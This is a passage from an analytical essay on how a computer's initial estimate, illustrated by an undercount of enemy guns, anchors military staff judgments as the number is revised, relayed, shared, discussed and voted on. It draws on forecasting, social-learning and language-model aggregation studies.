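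Suppose the system reports 120 guns and, an hour later, radar officers report 190. If both reports reach the intelligence officer together, the order effect could pull the revised figure below the midpoint of 155. If the officer has dealt with other business between the two, as is usual in a headquarters, the order may matter much less. However, a non-significant difference does not prove that there is no difference, and the laboratory anchors came with no reasons to trust one more than the other. If the radar is the better source, even the midpoint gives the count of 120 too much weight. By the time the officer revises the figure, the 120 may also be in several documents, which would give it an advantage unrelated to the officer's memory.

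### Planners who adjust a computer's forecast

Companies have long used software to forecast demand for each product, and their planners then adjust the forecasts. This is probably the best-documented case of people routinely revising a machine's numbers at work. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) covers 66,068 forecasts from four companies, along with the planners' final figures and the actual demand. Planners at three manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 percent of the forecasts. At a retailer with far more forecasts to check, they changed 14 percent in one product group and 8 percent in another. The rest were left unchanged, which gives the software's number a weight of 1 whether somebody approved it or nobody looked.

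The manufacturers' planners changed forecasts by a median of 20 percent when they raised them and 14 percent when they lowered them. A 20 percent rise would take the count of 120 guns to 144, but the true number is 67 percent higher than 120. Small changes aren't in themselves evidence of anchoring, though, because many of the forecasts may have needed little or no change.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that small changes to a forecast barely improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Larger ones tended to help, probably because planners made them only when they had good reasons. Cuts also worked better than increases. At the manufacturers, more than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute to optimism about sales. The manufacturers' adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points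 overall, but cuts alone would have lowered it by more than 20.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. The main reason to have a person adjust a forecast is to use relevant information that the software lacks, but they found little evidence that planners did this well. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. An officer who moves far from the machine's number has avoided anchoring on it, but hasn't necessarily corrected its error.

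When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, the error appeared to double, from 32 to 65 percent. Fildes and Goodwin then realised that the planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is more than the likely demand, and still calling the result a forecast. An officer who raises an estimate of 120 guns to 150 "to be safe" creates the same confusion, since the next reader may take 150 for the best estimate and add another margin.

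### Forecasters who revise in small steps

Economists can study longer sequences of revisions because many forecasters predict the same event repeatedly. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England paper, describes a survey in which fund managers forecast inflation for a date two years away, then made a new forecast for the same date every month until it was one month away.

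A forecaster who expects to raise the figure next month should raise it now, so if forecasters use all their information, one revision should not help anyone predict the next. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, checked this with forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to continue in the same direction, which suggests that forecasters were taking in news too slowly. Revisions can also tend to reverse the previous one, a pattern Clements (1997) discusses in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*.

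In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) found widespread signs of slow revision among professional forecasters and others, in the United States and abroad. In *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, they estimated that the error in the average forecast took between six months and a year to fall by half after a sudden economic change.

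An average forecast can be slow to reflect news even if every forecaster is sensible. If only half of them hear the news this month and revise fully, the average moves halfway. It also moves too little if they all hear an unreliable version and rightly hold back a little, because averaging largely cancels their separate misreadings but not their caution. In both cases, each forecaster's earlier revisions still shouldn't predict later ones, so a staff would learn more from one officer's record than from an average of several. An officer may also deliberately hold back to avoid disrupting other people's plans or looking indecisive, but can still record the new best estimate.

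### How quickly an error fades

Suppose an officer revises the gun count several times. Each time, the officer gives the number in hand the same weight w and takes the rest of the new estimate from fresh evidence. If that evidence is right on average, each revision multiplies the old error by w. After n revisions,

carried-over error = wⁿ × initial error

If w is 0.4, the initial error of −80 guns becomes −32, then −12.8, then −5.1. The table gives the average estimate for this officer and for two who keep more of the old number.

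| Weight on number in hand | Start | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 120 | 168 | 187.2 | 194.9 |
| 0.6 | 120 | 152 | 171.2 | 182.7 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 136 | 148.8 | 159.0 |

These are averages over many possible sets of evidence. A single reconnaissance flight might produce a count of 180 guns or 220, and the error in that count would also affect the estimate.

A sensible officer would give the current number more weight relative to the next report after each revision, because the number then reflects more evidence. If the system's count and every later report are equally accurate, the best estimate is their plain average. The count of 120 then makes up half of the estimate after one revision, a third after two and a quarter after three, and the average estimates are 160, 173 and 180. Even an officer who revises correctly therefore retains a quarter of the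 initial error after three revisions. The officer with a constant weight of 0.4 gets closer to 200 in this example, but over many cases would overreact to the latest report.

The error shrinks only if the officer uses new evidence. If the officer just rereads the system's report, the supposed new evidence is 120 again, and 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 120 is still 120, however many times the officer repeats this. A recent date on a running estimate therefore means little unless the officer also records what was new.

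Rereading one's own notes is no better. Suppose the officer's notes point to 220 guns and the officer, with w still at 0.4, uses them to revise the estimate three times. The estimate rises from 120 to 180, then 204, then 213.6. This removes almost all of the machine's error, but only because the officer counted the same notes three times. If the notes had pointed to 300, the estimate would have passed the true number and kept climbing toward 300.

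New evidence can also share part of the old error. If every later flight uses a similar camera and misses the same 50 guns under nets, the reports will average 150. With w at 0.4, the estimate rises to 138, 145.2 and 148.1 before settling at 150. Because the revisions get smaller each time, the staff could easily think they are close to the true number when they are still 50 guns short.

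## Passing a number from desk to desk, and posting it where everyone sees it

An officer who revises the gun count several times can reduce the system's error by using new evidence each time. But in a headquarters, a different person usually handles the count next, and how much of the error remains depends on which version of the number that person sees.

In a relay chain, each person sees only the previous person's number. For example, an intelligence officer reads the system's count of 120 guns and passes on a revised figure. The artillery officer then revises that figure without seeing the 120. With a shared record, such as a database or a wall display, everyone sees the original 120.

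### The same officers in two arrangements

Suppose each officer gives the number they see a weight of 0.4 and has independent evidence that is right on average. In a relay, the error shrinks at each desk, just as it does when one officer keeps revising, but with a shared record every officer starts from the full error of −80.

| Desk | Average estimate in a relay | Carried-over error | Average estimate from a shared record | Carried-over error |
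|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 168 | −32 | 168 | −32 |
| Second | 187.2 | −12.8 | 168 | −32 |
| Third | 194.9 | −5.1 | 168 | −32 |

The shared record adds the same 32-gun shortfall to every desk's estimate, whether there are three desks or thirty. This is a common error, meaning one that people share because they saw the same source. Averaging doesn't remove it, though it does reduce independent error. If the officers' own judgments are typically off by 40 guns, each officer's figure contains 0.6 × 40, or 24 guns, of independent error. Averaging nine officers' figures cuts the 24 to 8 but leaves the 32-gun shortfall.

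A relay removes good information as well as bad. If the system's count had been exactly right, the third officer in the relay would still typically be off by 26 guns, because by then the figure consists almost entirely of the officers' own judgments. The average of three officers reading the shared record would typically be off by only 14. With the count 80 guns too low, the relay does better, with a typical error of 27 guns against 35 for the shared-record average. The better arrangement therefore depends on how accurate the system is.

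Correcting the number through the relay also requires officers who know something about guns. The supply officer copies the figure, and the movement planner copies it from the supply annex. If only the intelligence officer has independent evidence, the estimate is 168 at all three desks. So a long list of offices that have handled a number doesn't show that anyone has corrected it.

Many staffs will mix the two arrangements. An officer may receive 168 from the previous desk while 120 is still on the display. If the officer averages the two before adding independent evidence, the new estimate is 0.4 × 144 + 0.6 × 200, or 177.6, compared with 187.2 in a pure relay. If every later officer does the same, the estimates settle at 180. Lengthening the chain does not close the remaining gap of 20 guns, because each officer who averages in the displayed number restores some of the error that the previous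 officer removed.

### How far one person's judgment travelled in a relay

In *Reach and speed of judgment propagation in the laboratory*, Moussaïd, Herzog and colleagues (2017) built 20 relay chains of six people. Participants watched 50 dots, some moving in a common direction and the rest at random, and estimated the angle of that direction. The first member of each chain, whose answers the researchers had recorded earlier, did an easy version in which half the dots moved together, while the other five did a version in which only 5 percent did. In each of 15 rounds, a participant made an estimate, saw the previous member's final answer, could revise the estimate, and then saw the correct angle.

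The first member's accuracy spread only a short way down the chain. The second person was benefiting after about two rounds, the third after four and the fourth after about eight. The fifth and sixth rarely benefited at all. In simulations based on the participants' behaviour, the influence took almost three times as long to reach each person as it had to reach the one before, and even after 100 rounds it had spread only three or four people from its source.

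Moussaïd and colleagues found two causes. One was distortion. People who adopted a partner's answer had to redraw it as an arrow with a mouse, and they did so imprecisely or changed it slightly on purpose. In the simulations, distortion alone would have let the influence reach about ten people. The other cause was that people judged a partner's errors more harshly than their own. The model that best fitted their behaviour had them keep a running score of the partner's quality:

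new score = old score + own error − 2 × partner's error

People ignored a partner with a low score, compromised with one in the middle and copied one with a high score. If a third member's own answers are usually 60 degrees off and the second member is equally bad, the second member's score falls by 60 each round. Once the second member has learned to copy the first and is only 15 degrees off, the score rises by 30 a round, so it takes two good rounds to make up for each bad one. With equal weighting, the bad rounds would have left the score unchanged and each good one would have added 45. The delay grows at each step because everybody has to wait for the person ahead to improve, and then for that person's score to recover from the early bad rounds.

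The experiment doesn't show that a wrong machine estimate would also die out after three or four desks. People copied the first member's answers because they had seen them turn out right, and an inaccurate first member would presumably have lost all influence within a few rounds. A staff rarely learns the true number of guns at the end of each round of planning, so it can't discount a bad source in this way. An estimate may also be distorted less between desks than answers were in the experiment, since an officer who types "120" into an annex copies it perfectly.

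### What gets lost when people pass information on

People passing a number along may preserve it better than the information that came with it. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers counted how many separate pieces of information came up in each conversation.

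In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second passed on 13, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which also reached the end. Although the first person in each chain had read the same articles, one chain ended up discussing Greenpeace protests and another breast-feeding.

The overall impression of danger held up much better. Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones, so the conversations became more negative as they got shorter. People who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements, although this link was fairly weak. Listeners moved about 45 percent of the way from their initial view towards the impression they received (w = 0.45). That figure is rough because hardly anyone had heard of triclosan, so the researchers had to infer initial views from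 people's attitudes to chemicals in general.

In simulations of longer chains, the message drifted towards what the members already believed, even if it first supported the opposite view. The relay in the table above works only because the officers' own judgments are right on average. If they all expect a weak enemy, a long relay will replace the machine's error with theirs. Stress might alter this process in a headquarters, since a later experiment, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, found less amplification among acutely stressed people.

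When people pass on a number, the most important information they can lose is probably how far to trust it. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, had 540 people listen to spoken forecasts of house prices and a retailer's revenue, then pass them on in voice messages. The forecasts varied in whether they predicted a rise or a fall, and in whether the speaker sounded well informed or admitted to guessing. Another 1,510 people heard either the originals or the retellings and judged what the original speaker had predicted and how reliable the prediction was.

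A single retelling removed about a third of the difference that listeners perceived between high and low forecasts, and about 90 percent of the difference they perceived between reliable and unreliable ones. Graeber and colleagues then repeated the experiment with speakers who gave numbers, such as a predicted fall of about 8 percent with either 90 percent or 10 percent confidence. This time, retelling removed only 13 percent of the perceived difference between high and low forecasts, but still removed 89 percent of that between reliable and unreliable ones.

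Retelling made good forecasts seem less reliable than they were and bad ones more reliable, but it did not make listeners more sceptical on average. An officer who can't tell a system that deserves a weight of 0.8 from one that deserves 0.2 might give both 0.5. If the poor system produced the count of 120, the carried-over error is then −40 guns, instead of the −16 that a weight of 0.2 would give. The officer would also give the good system too little weight. A later version of the paper, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2026), *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information*, reports that this loss of information about reliability also made people's subsequent decisions substantially less efficient.

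The people who left out the reliability remembered it when the researchers asked, and thought it was about as important as the forecast, but it didn't come to mind while they were talking. When the recording screen reminded them to mention both, the reliability was no longer lost more than the forecast. A staff could easily do something similar by putting a box for reliability next to every number on a briefing slide. However, the experiment tested voice messages between strangers, and a busy officer might fill in the box without thinking.

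Something similar seems to happen inside intelligence organisations. Graeber and colleagues quote a RAND review of the 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons, which found that the estimate "contained several qualifiers that were dropped" from its executive summary. As the draft moved up the chain of command, people also treated its conclusions as more definite.

### Errors in a shared record

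A shared record avoids these retellings, but an error in it reaches everyone at once. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, tested whether this matters by adding errors of the same size in two places. They put 600 online participants into groups of four and had them estimate the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. Each participant saw a thermometer and, from the second round on, the other three members' estimates from the previous round.

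The thermometer was always right, but the researchers told participants that it might not be. The temperature was somewhere between 50 and 250, with no unit, and stayed the same throughout. First estimates averaged 14 to 18 degrees too low, evidently because many people found the higher readings implausible for a room.

In the control groups, participants saw one another's estimates exactly. In a second set of groups, the software added a separate random error of up to 5 degrees for each reader, so that if one member entered 150, the others might read 154, 147 and 151. In a third set, it added the error before storing the estimate, so all three might read 154. Salahshour and colleagues described how people revised their estimates with an equation:

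change in estimate = ω × (thermometer − estimate) + σ × (others' average − estimate) + random variation

Here ω is the weight on the thermometer and σ is the weight on the other members' estimates shown on the participant's screen. With the others' estimates included in the equation, ω was close to zero in all three conditions. Participants could see a correct thermometer in every round, but after the first they mostly revised towards one another's estimates.

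The researchers considered a group to be in a wrong consensus if its members' estimates were on average within 5 degrees of the group's mean, but that mean was at least 5 degrees from the truth. They considered a participant to be in harmful consensus if the participant's estimate was on average within 5 degrees of the others' estimates but at least 5 degrees from the truth.

| Measure | No added error | Separate error for each reader | Error added before storage |
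|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on others' estimates (σ) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Share of rounds a group spent in wrong consensus | 16.2% | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| Participants in harmful consensus, whole task | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| Participants in harmful consensus, early rounds | 13.0% | 10.8% | 21.5% |

Groups with stored errors spent about twice as long in agreement on a wrong answer as groups whose readers saw separate errors. About half the groups in every condition reached a wrong consensus at some point, but those with stored errors stayed in it longer. People gave almost the same weight to the others' estimates in both conditions, so the difference can't come from greater conformity.

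When four readers each see three separately altered estimates, there are 12 independent errors, which largely cancel in the group's average. When the software alters each estimate before storing it, there are only four. Each error had a variance of 10, so their average has a variance of 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.83, with separate errors and 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5, with stored ones. In a group of N people, stored errors produce N − 1 times as much variance as separate ones. In a staff of 20, errors in the record would therefore add 19 times as much variance as private misreadings of the same size.

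Average error was higher with stored errors than with separate ones, but neither condition differed reliably from control. The time groups spent in wrong consensus also did not differ reliably between control groups and those with stored errors. The clearest sign that stored errors did harm, compared with a clean record, is the early rise in harmful consensus from 13 to 21.5 percent. Separate errors may have helped a little, because groups that saw them were more likely than control groups to leave a wrong consensus. This hardly justifies deliberately adding errors to a staff's displays, but it suggests that perfect copying is harmful if everyone copies the same mistake.

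A group's shared bias in the first round predicted a participant's later error much more strongly than the participant's own first error did, with standardised coefficients of 0.592 and 0.162 in a model that included both. Salahshour and colleagues measured shared bias by averaging the four members' signed first-round errors and taking the absolute value. The shared bias is 20 degrees if all four people are 20 degrees too low, but zero if two are 20 degrees too low and two are 20 degrees too high, although each person is just as wrong.

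This finding bears on first machine estimates because a shared record produces this kind of bias. Four officers who make their own estimates will probably err in different directions, but if all four read 120 first, they are likely to err in the same direction before they discuss it. However, the experiment did not assign the starting bias at random, so groups with a large bias may have done worse for other reasons, such as a room temperature that was harder to believe.

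A more basic difference from the gun count is that the machine in the temperature task was right, and people went wrong by trusting it too little. The errors in the record were also small and changed every round, whereas the error in an incorrect count of 120 guns would be large and would stay on the display until someone corrected it. The experiment shows that sharing an error makes it last longer, but not how long a group would keep an error that came from the instrument itself.

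### GPT agents on the same task

Salahshour and colleagues gave the task to groups of four AI agents, using two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They ran each model at two settings, one that made its answers nearly deterministic and one that allowed random variation. They tested 100 groups for each combination of model, setting and condition.

The agents were much more accurate than people. At least 96 percent of GPT-4o-mini's first answers were within one degree of the truth, and its later errors stayed near zero. GPT-3.5-turbo was less accurate in both noisy conditions than in the control condition, but it did worse with stored errors than with separate ones only at the deterministic setting. Like people, both models reported lower confidence when the other agents' estimates were noisy, but neither showed the human tendency to settle on a wrong value the group shared.

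An agent could score almost perfectly on this task by copying the thermometer, which is ideal when the machine is right. But given a faulty count of 120 guns, an agent with the same habit would answer 120, and so would the other three agents. The results therefore don't show that AI agents resist shared errors in general. Both models were also several generations old when the paper appeared, and newer ones may behave differently.

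### When sensible people ignore their own evidence

An early error can also persist without anchoring or carelessness. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, described people who act one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones did. An informational cascade begins when the next person's best choice is to follow the others, regardless of what that person privately knows.

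In a simple example, officers declare in turn whether the enemy has fewer than 150 guns, which would permit an attack. Both answers seem equally likely at first. Each officer has one private report that is right two times in three, and an officer who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by that report. The enemy actually has 200 guns, but the first two officers happen to have misleading reports, and both declare "fewer".

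The third officer's report correctly indicates more than 150. But the first two declarations reveal two reports of "fewer", so the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of "fewer", and the third officer sensibly says "fewer" too. The fourth officer knows that the third would have said this whatever the report indicated, so the third declaration adds no information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also says "fewer", as does everyone after that. A hundred officers can agree because of two wrong reports, even though most of the other 98 have correct reports that they never share. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues call this a complete blockage of learning in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of later research.

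A machine estimate can start a cascade before any officer has spoken. Suppose software that is right 80 percent of the time reports fewer than 150 guns. The odds in favour of its answer are 4 to 1. An officer's contrary report lowers them to 2 to 1, which still favours the software's answer, so the first officer follows it and so does everyone else. Their declarations therefore reveal nothing about their own reports, and the staff is right 80 percent of the time, the same as the software alone. If nine officers had pooled their reports with the software's answer, they would have been right about 90 percent of the time.

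Every officer in this example gives the machine's estimate the right weight, but the loss comes from what they pass on. Training officers to resist anchoring would not fix this, and might make their own answers worse.

Seeing people's reasons can stop a cascade because reasons contain evidence that conclusions leave out. In the version without software, if the third officer says "I would go along with 'fewer', but my photographs show more than 150", the fourth can count two reports of "fewer" against one of "more". A fourth report of more than 150 makes the count two to two, and a fifth makes it three to two for the correct answer. If the officers gave only their conclusions, the count would stay at two to none for "fewer".

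Cascades are also fragile, since they rest on so little evidence. Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes on the 1992 paper, points out that a small amount of new public information can radically change what everyone does. In the example, a single published report of more than 150 guns would get the officers using their own reports again. An officer whose own report also indicated more than 150 would then have two reports on each side and could declare "more".

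As Moussaïd and colleagues note, this kind of cascade needs a limited set of options, and everyone must be able to see what others choose. A numerical estimate gives readers more information than a yes or no. If they know that an officer started from 120, gave that figure a weight of 0.4 and wrote 168, they can work out that the officer's own evidence pointed to 200. Staffs lose this advantage when they turn the count into a risk score or a recommendation to attack, or when they display only the latest figure. Recording each officer's unaided estimate beside the revised one would preserve it.

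## How discussion combines estimates that share an error

When officers who have each read the system's count meet to agree on one figure, they often settle near the average of their estimates. Averaging reduces their independent errors but not the error they share from reading the same count, so the group's figure can be more accurate than the individual estimates and still be pulled just as far toward the system's count.

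### Five officers and one wrong count

Suppose five officers have private estimates that scatter around the true value of 200 with a standard deviation of 50, and each gives the machine's estimate of 120 a weight of 0.4. As with the shared record, their revised estimates average 168, so they share an error of −32. The standard deviation shrinks to 0.6 × 50, or 30, so each officer also has an individual error of typically about 30.

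Let b be the common error, s the standard deviation of the individual errors around it, r the correlation that remains between those individual errors, and n the number of officers. The error of the average is b plus the average of the individual errors. Averaging doesn't change b, so it contributes b² to the expected squared error. The rest is the variance of the average individual error. To find it, add up n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then divide by n². This gives

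expected squared error = b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

*When is a crowd wise?* (2014) also measures accuracy by squared error and allows members' estimates to be biased and correlated. It notes that another measure, such as average absolute error, can lead to different conclusions.

If the individual errors are independent, r is 0. One officer's expected squared error is then 1,024 + 900 = 1,924, and the typical error is the square root of that, about 44 guns. For the average of five officers, the expected squared error is 1,024 + 180 = 1,204, and the typical error is about 35 guns. The group is more accurate than one officer, but its estimate is still 32 guns closer to the machine's than it would have been without the machine. With a thousand officers, the typical error would be about 32 guns, almost all of it from the machine.

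The officers may also have trained together or used the same map, in which case r is above 0. If r is 0.3, the typical error of the five-officer average is about 38. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Here the individual judgments of five officers are worth those of about 2.3 independent officers, and adding more officers would never raise that number above 3.3.

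Adding a near-copy of an existing opinion can make the average less accurate. In an example from *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025), two people's errors have variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1, as if the second person had copied the first and added noise. The variance of their average is 1.25, which is higher than the first person's variance alone. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.75.

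### Why a machine can help one officer and hurt five

In the example, an unaided officer's estimate is typically off by 50 guns, and that of an officer who uses the machine is off by 44, so any of the five could truthfully say that the machine helps. But the average of five unaided estimates is typically off by only 22 guns, compared with 35 when all five officers use the machine. Averaging removes most of the officers' individual errors even without the machine, so the machine's main effect on the average is to add an error they all share.

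The right weight for the machine's number therefore depends on how many people will use it. Suppose the system is typically off by 80 guns. By the formula for justified weight, an officer working alone should give its number a weight of 0.28. The average of five unaided officers is much more reliable than one officer's estimate, so the group should give the machine only 0.07. If each officer uses 0.28 and the group then averages the results, the machine's weight is still 0.28, about four times what it should be. This happens even though no officer has made a mistake in their own estimate, because the group has counted one source as if it were five.

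### When discussion leaves the shift intact

Suppose the five officers read out their revised figures and settle on the average. The expected result is 168, the same as for an officer working alone, so discussion has left the anchoring intact. Using the median or the trimmed mean, which leaves out the extremes, would not remove the shared error either. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) point out in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* that if every estimate rises or falls by the same amount, so do all three measures.

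They measured the effect with 15 language models, each of which estimated 529 rough quantities hundreds of times. A model's answers to the same question shared most of their error. Teams of 30 copies of a model had a median of 1.7 percent less error than a single copy, when unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74 percent. Three rounds of debate cut the disagreement within teams by 93 percent but left the shared error essentially unchanged. These errors came from the models themselves, but combining estimates would also fail to remove an error they shared because of an anchor, for the same mathematical reason.

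The officers would still have good reason to think the meeting had helped. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, show that the members' average squared error always equals the squared error of the group's mean plus the variance of the members' estimates. In the example, the average squared error of 1,924 is the mean's squared error of 1,204 plus a variance of 720. If all five officers adopt the mean, the variance falls to zero and the officers' typical error falls from 44 to 35, although the group's mean hasn't moved.

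Members' estimates can improve even when discussion amplifies anchoring. If discussion moved the common error from −32 to −36, the group's typical error would be 38 instead of 35, still below the 44 the officers started with. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six published papers and found that estimates became more similar in 90 percent of them, so such improvement is probably common. A staff therefore can't judge whether discussion dampened anchoring by asking members whether their own estimates got better.

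### Evidence that can dampen the shift

Discussion reduces anchoring when it brings in evidence that the group's figure doesn't yet reflect. A drone report from that morning would qualify if it didn't come from the same cameras as the original count.

The officers' private evidence can also help if they share it separately from the machine's count. An officer who says only "168" has already mixed the two. If all five instead say what their own sources indicated before they saw the 120, the group learns that five sources average around 200. It can then count the machine once, as a sixth and less reliable source, with the weight of 0.07. The estimate would be about 194, and the shift would fall from 32 guns to 6.

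To do this, the officers need a record of their unaided estimates and some idea of how reliable the machine is. If they pooled those estimates perfectly but still gave the machine a weight of 0.4, they would get 168 again.

### Repeated averaging with unequal influence

In most groups, some people have more influence than others. In a simple model of this, each member repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everyone's current estimates, including their own. It is known as the DeGroot model, after the statistician who popularised it, though *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) traces the idea to earlier work by French on social power. If everyone influences everyone else at least indirectly and keeps some weight on their own view, the estimates converge to a weighted average of the initial ones. Each person's weight in that average measures their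 influence.

Suppose a colonel gives the machine's estimate a weight of 0.8, while four other officers give it 0.3. If everyone's private evidence points to 200, the colonel starts at 136 and the others at 176. The average is again 168. In each round, the colonel's new figure is 0.8 times the colonel's previous figure plus 0.2 times the others' average. The others each put a weight of 0.3 on the colonel's figure and 0.7 on their own.

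| Round | Colonel | Each other officer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 136 | 176 |
| 1 | 144 | 164 |
| 2 | 148 | 158 |
| 3 | 150 | 155 |
| Eventually | 152 | 152 |

The colonel ends up with 60 percent of the influence and the others with 10 percent each. The group's final weight on the machine's estimate is the average of its members' weights, in proportion to their influence, which comes to 0.6 (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3). Discussion has amplified the anchoring, increasing the shift towards the machine from 32 guns to 48, even though nobody looked at the machine's number again.

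The same structure can reduce anchoring if the person in charge ignores the machine. Suppose the colonel does so and starts at 200, while the others give the machine's estimate a weight of 0.5 and start at 160. The average is still 168, but the group converges on 184, which halves the shift from 32 to 16.

Pilgrim and Becker give a general formula for the change:

change in the group's mean = inequality of influence × correlation between influence and error × spread of the initial estimates

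In both examples, inequality (the standard deviation of influence divided by its mean) is 1 and the spread is 16 guns. With the anchored colonel, the correlation is −1 because the most influential person has the lowest estimate, so the mean falls by 16. With the resistant colonel, the correlation is +1 and the mean rises by 16. The mean doesn't change if influence is equal or uncorrelated with people's errors.

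Influence may favour the more accurate members of a group. Pilgrim and Becker note that more accurate people tend to put less weight on others' opinions, which gives them more influence in a DeGroot group. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) describes several rules by which a group might reach its answer, including a similar one in which the group follows the members who were least willing to change their minds, presumably because they had better information. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes each person's final estimate as a mix of private and social information, with weights that add up to 1, so a resistant person is one who gives private information a high weight.

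But someone who resists colleagues may still defer to the machine. The colonel who trusted the software was also the most stubborn person in the room. A group that mistook this stubbornness for knowledge would amplify the anchoring.

### A machine that stays in the conversation

A fixed machine estimate can have the same effect as a stubborn member too. Suppose the officers all agree on 168, but the display still shows 120 and they give it a weight of 0.1 in every further round. Their figure falls to 163, then 159, then 155. After ten rounds it is about 137, and it would eventually approach 120, although they have learned nothing new about the guns. Even a small weight, if they apply it again at every meeting, eventually removes the influence of what they knew at the start.

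A display that updates doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds to the DeGroot model an AI system that averages people's current beliefs and feeds the result back to them. The system has no outside information, so the best it can do is help people reach the plain average of their original beliefs. If it updates slowly enough, some choice of weights for different people's beliefs reliably improves learning across a range of networks, but no choice does if it updates too quickly.

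The system increasingly learns from beliefs it has already influenced. In a headquarters, an assistant that summarised the sections' running estimates every hour could likewise take figures the staff had copied from its last summary and present them as the staff's current view. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, in their model, separate systems for separate topics reliably improved learning, and that replacing them with one global system made learning worse on at least one topic. This is a theoretical result about long-run beliefs, though, and a staff may need an answer the same day.

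### When estimates near the others count more

In the DeGroot examples the influence came from habits of trust that stayed the same throughout. The psychologist J. H. Davis proposed a model in which it comes from the estimates themselves. In his social judgment scheme, a member whose estimate is close to the others' has more influence than one who is far away. Pape (2020), in *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis*, gives the formula, which for two members k and l is built from the closeness of their estimates x:

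closeness of k and l = e^(−θ × |xₖ − xₗ|)

Each member's influence is the sum of their closeness to all the other members, divided by the total of these sums for the whole group. Pape sets θ to 1 for scores from 0 to 100. At θ = 0, everyone would have equal influence, and as θ rises, members far from the others have less.

Suppose three officers estimate 150, 160 and 200 guns. The correct number is 200, and the first two officers have moved towards the machine's estimate. If one unit of distance is ten guns, those two are one unit apart, and their closeness is 0.368. The third officer is five units from the first and four from the second, so the closeness values are only 0.007 and 0.018. The influence shares are 48, 49 and 3 percent. The third officer has little influence because the other two moved towards the machine's estimate. The predicted group estimate is about 157, compared with a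 plain average of 170.

The same rule helps if two officers resist. With estimates of 190, 200 and 140, the officer at 140 gets about 1 percent of the influence, and the prediction is 194, compared with an average of 177. If estimates scatter evenly around 168, the prediction stays near 168. The scheme therefore favours whichever side has more people close together, which will often be the anchored side when the whole staff has read the same number.

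Pilgrim and Becker call the tendency for average opinions to have more influence "herding", and find that it generally makes groups less accurate. Pape considers the experimental evidence for Davis's scheme good, but says it is the wrong model when a member with an extreme opinion can plausibly demonstrate that the opinion is correct, has authority over the others, or is someone the group recognises as an expert. All three situations are common on a staff. For example, an intelligence officer who estimates 200 and shows the others a photograph of the missing guns should have far more than 3 percent of the influence.

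Pape also describes a workshop at Britain's National Audit Office where participants scored 35 options individually, then saw the median score for each before discussing them. They adopted the median for 31 of the 35. Pape attributes this to anchoring, but it may have been a sensible way to save time, and nobody ran the workshop without the medians for comparison. Still, the result suggests that showing a group a number can cut its discussion short.

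### Voting on the decision

A group may vote on what to do without agreeing on an estimate. Suppose officers will support an attack if they think the enemy has at most 150 guns. The enemy actually has 200, so attacking would be a mistake. If the officers' estimates vary independently around 168 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30, each officer has a 27 percent chance of supporting the attack. The chance that at least three of five support it is only 13 percent, so a majority vote is less likely to lead to the mistake than one officer deciding alone.

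If the officers give the machine a weight of 0.7, their estimates average 144 with a standard deviation of 15, and each officer has a 66 percent chance of supporting the attack. A majority will support it 77 percent of the time, so the voting rule that corrected a mild bias makes this stronger one worse.

*Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) reviewed the evidence on whether groups or individuals are more biased and found no general pattern. Its theoretical analysis, which uses an earlier model by Davis, suggests that the answer depends on the size of the group, the strength and kind of individual bias, and most of all on how the group combines its members' judgments into one. If an experiment finds less anchoring in groups, the reason may therefore be the way those groups combined their judgments.

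### Agreement that looks like confirmation

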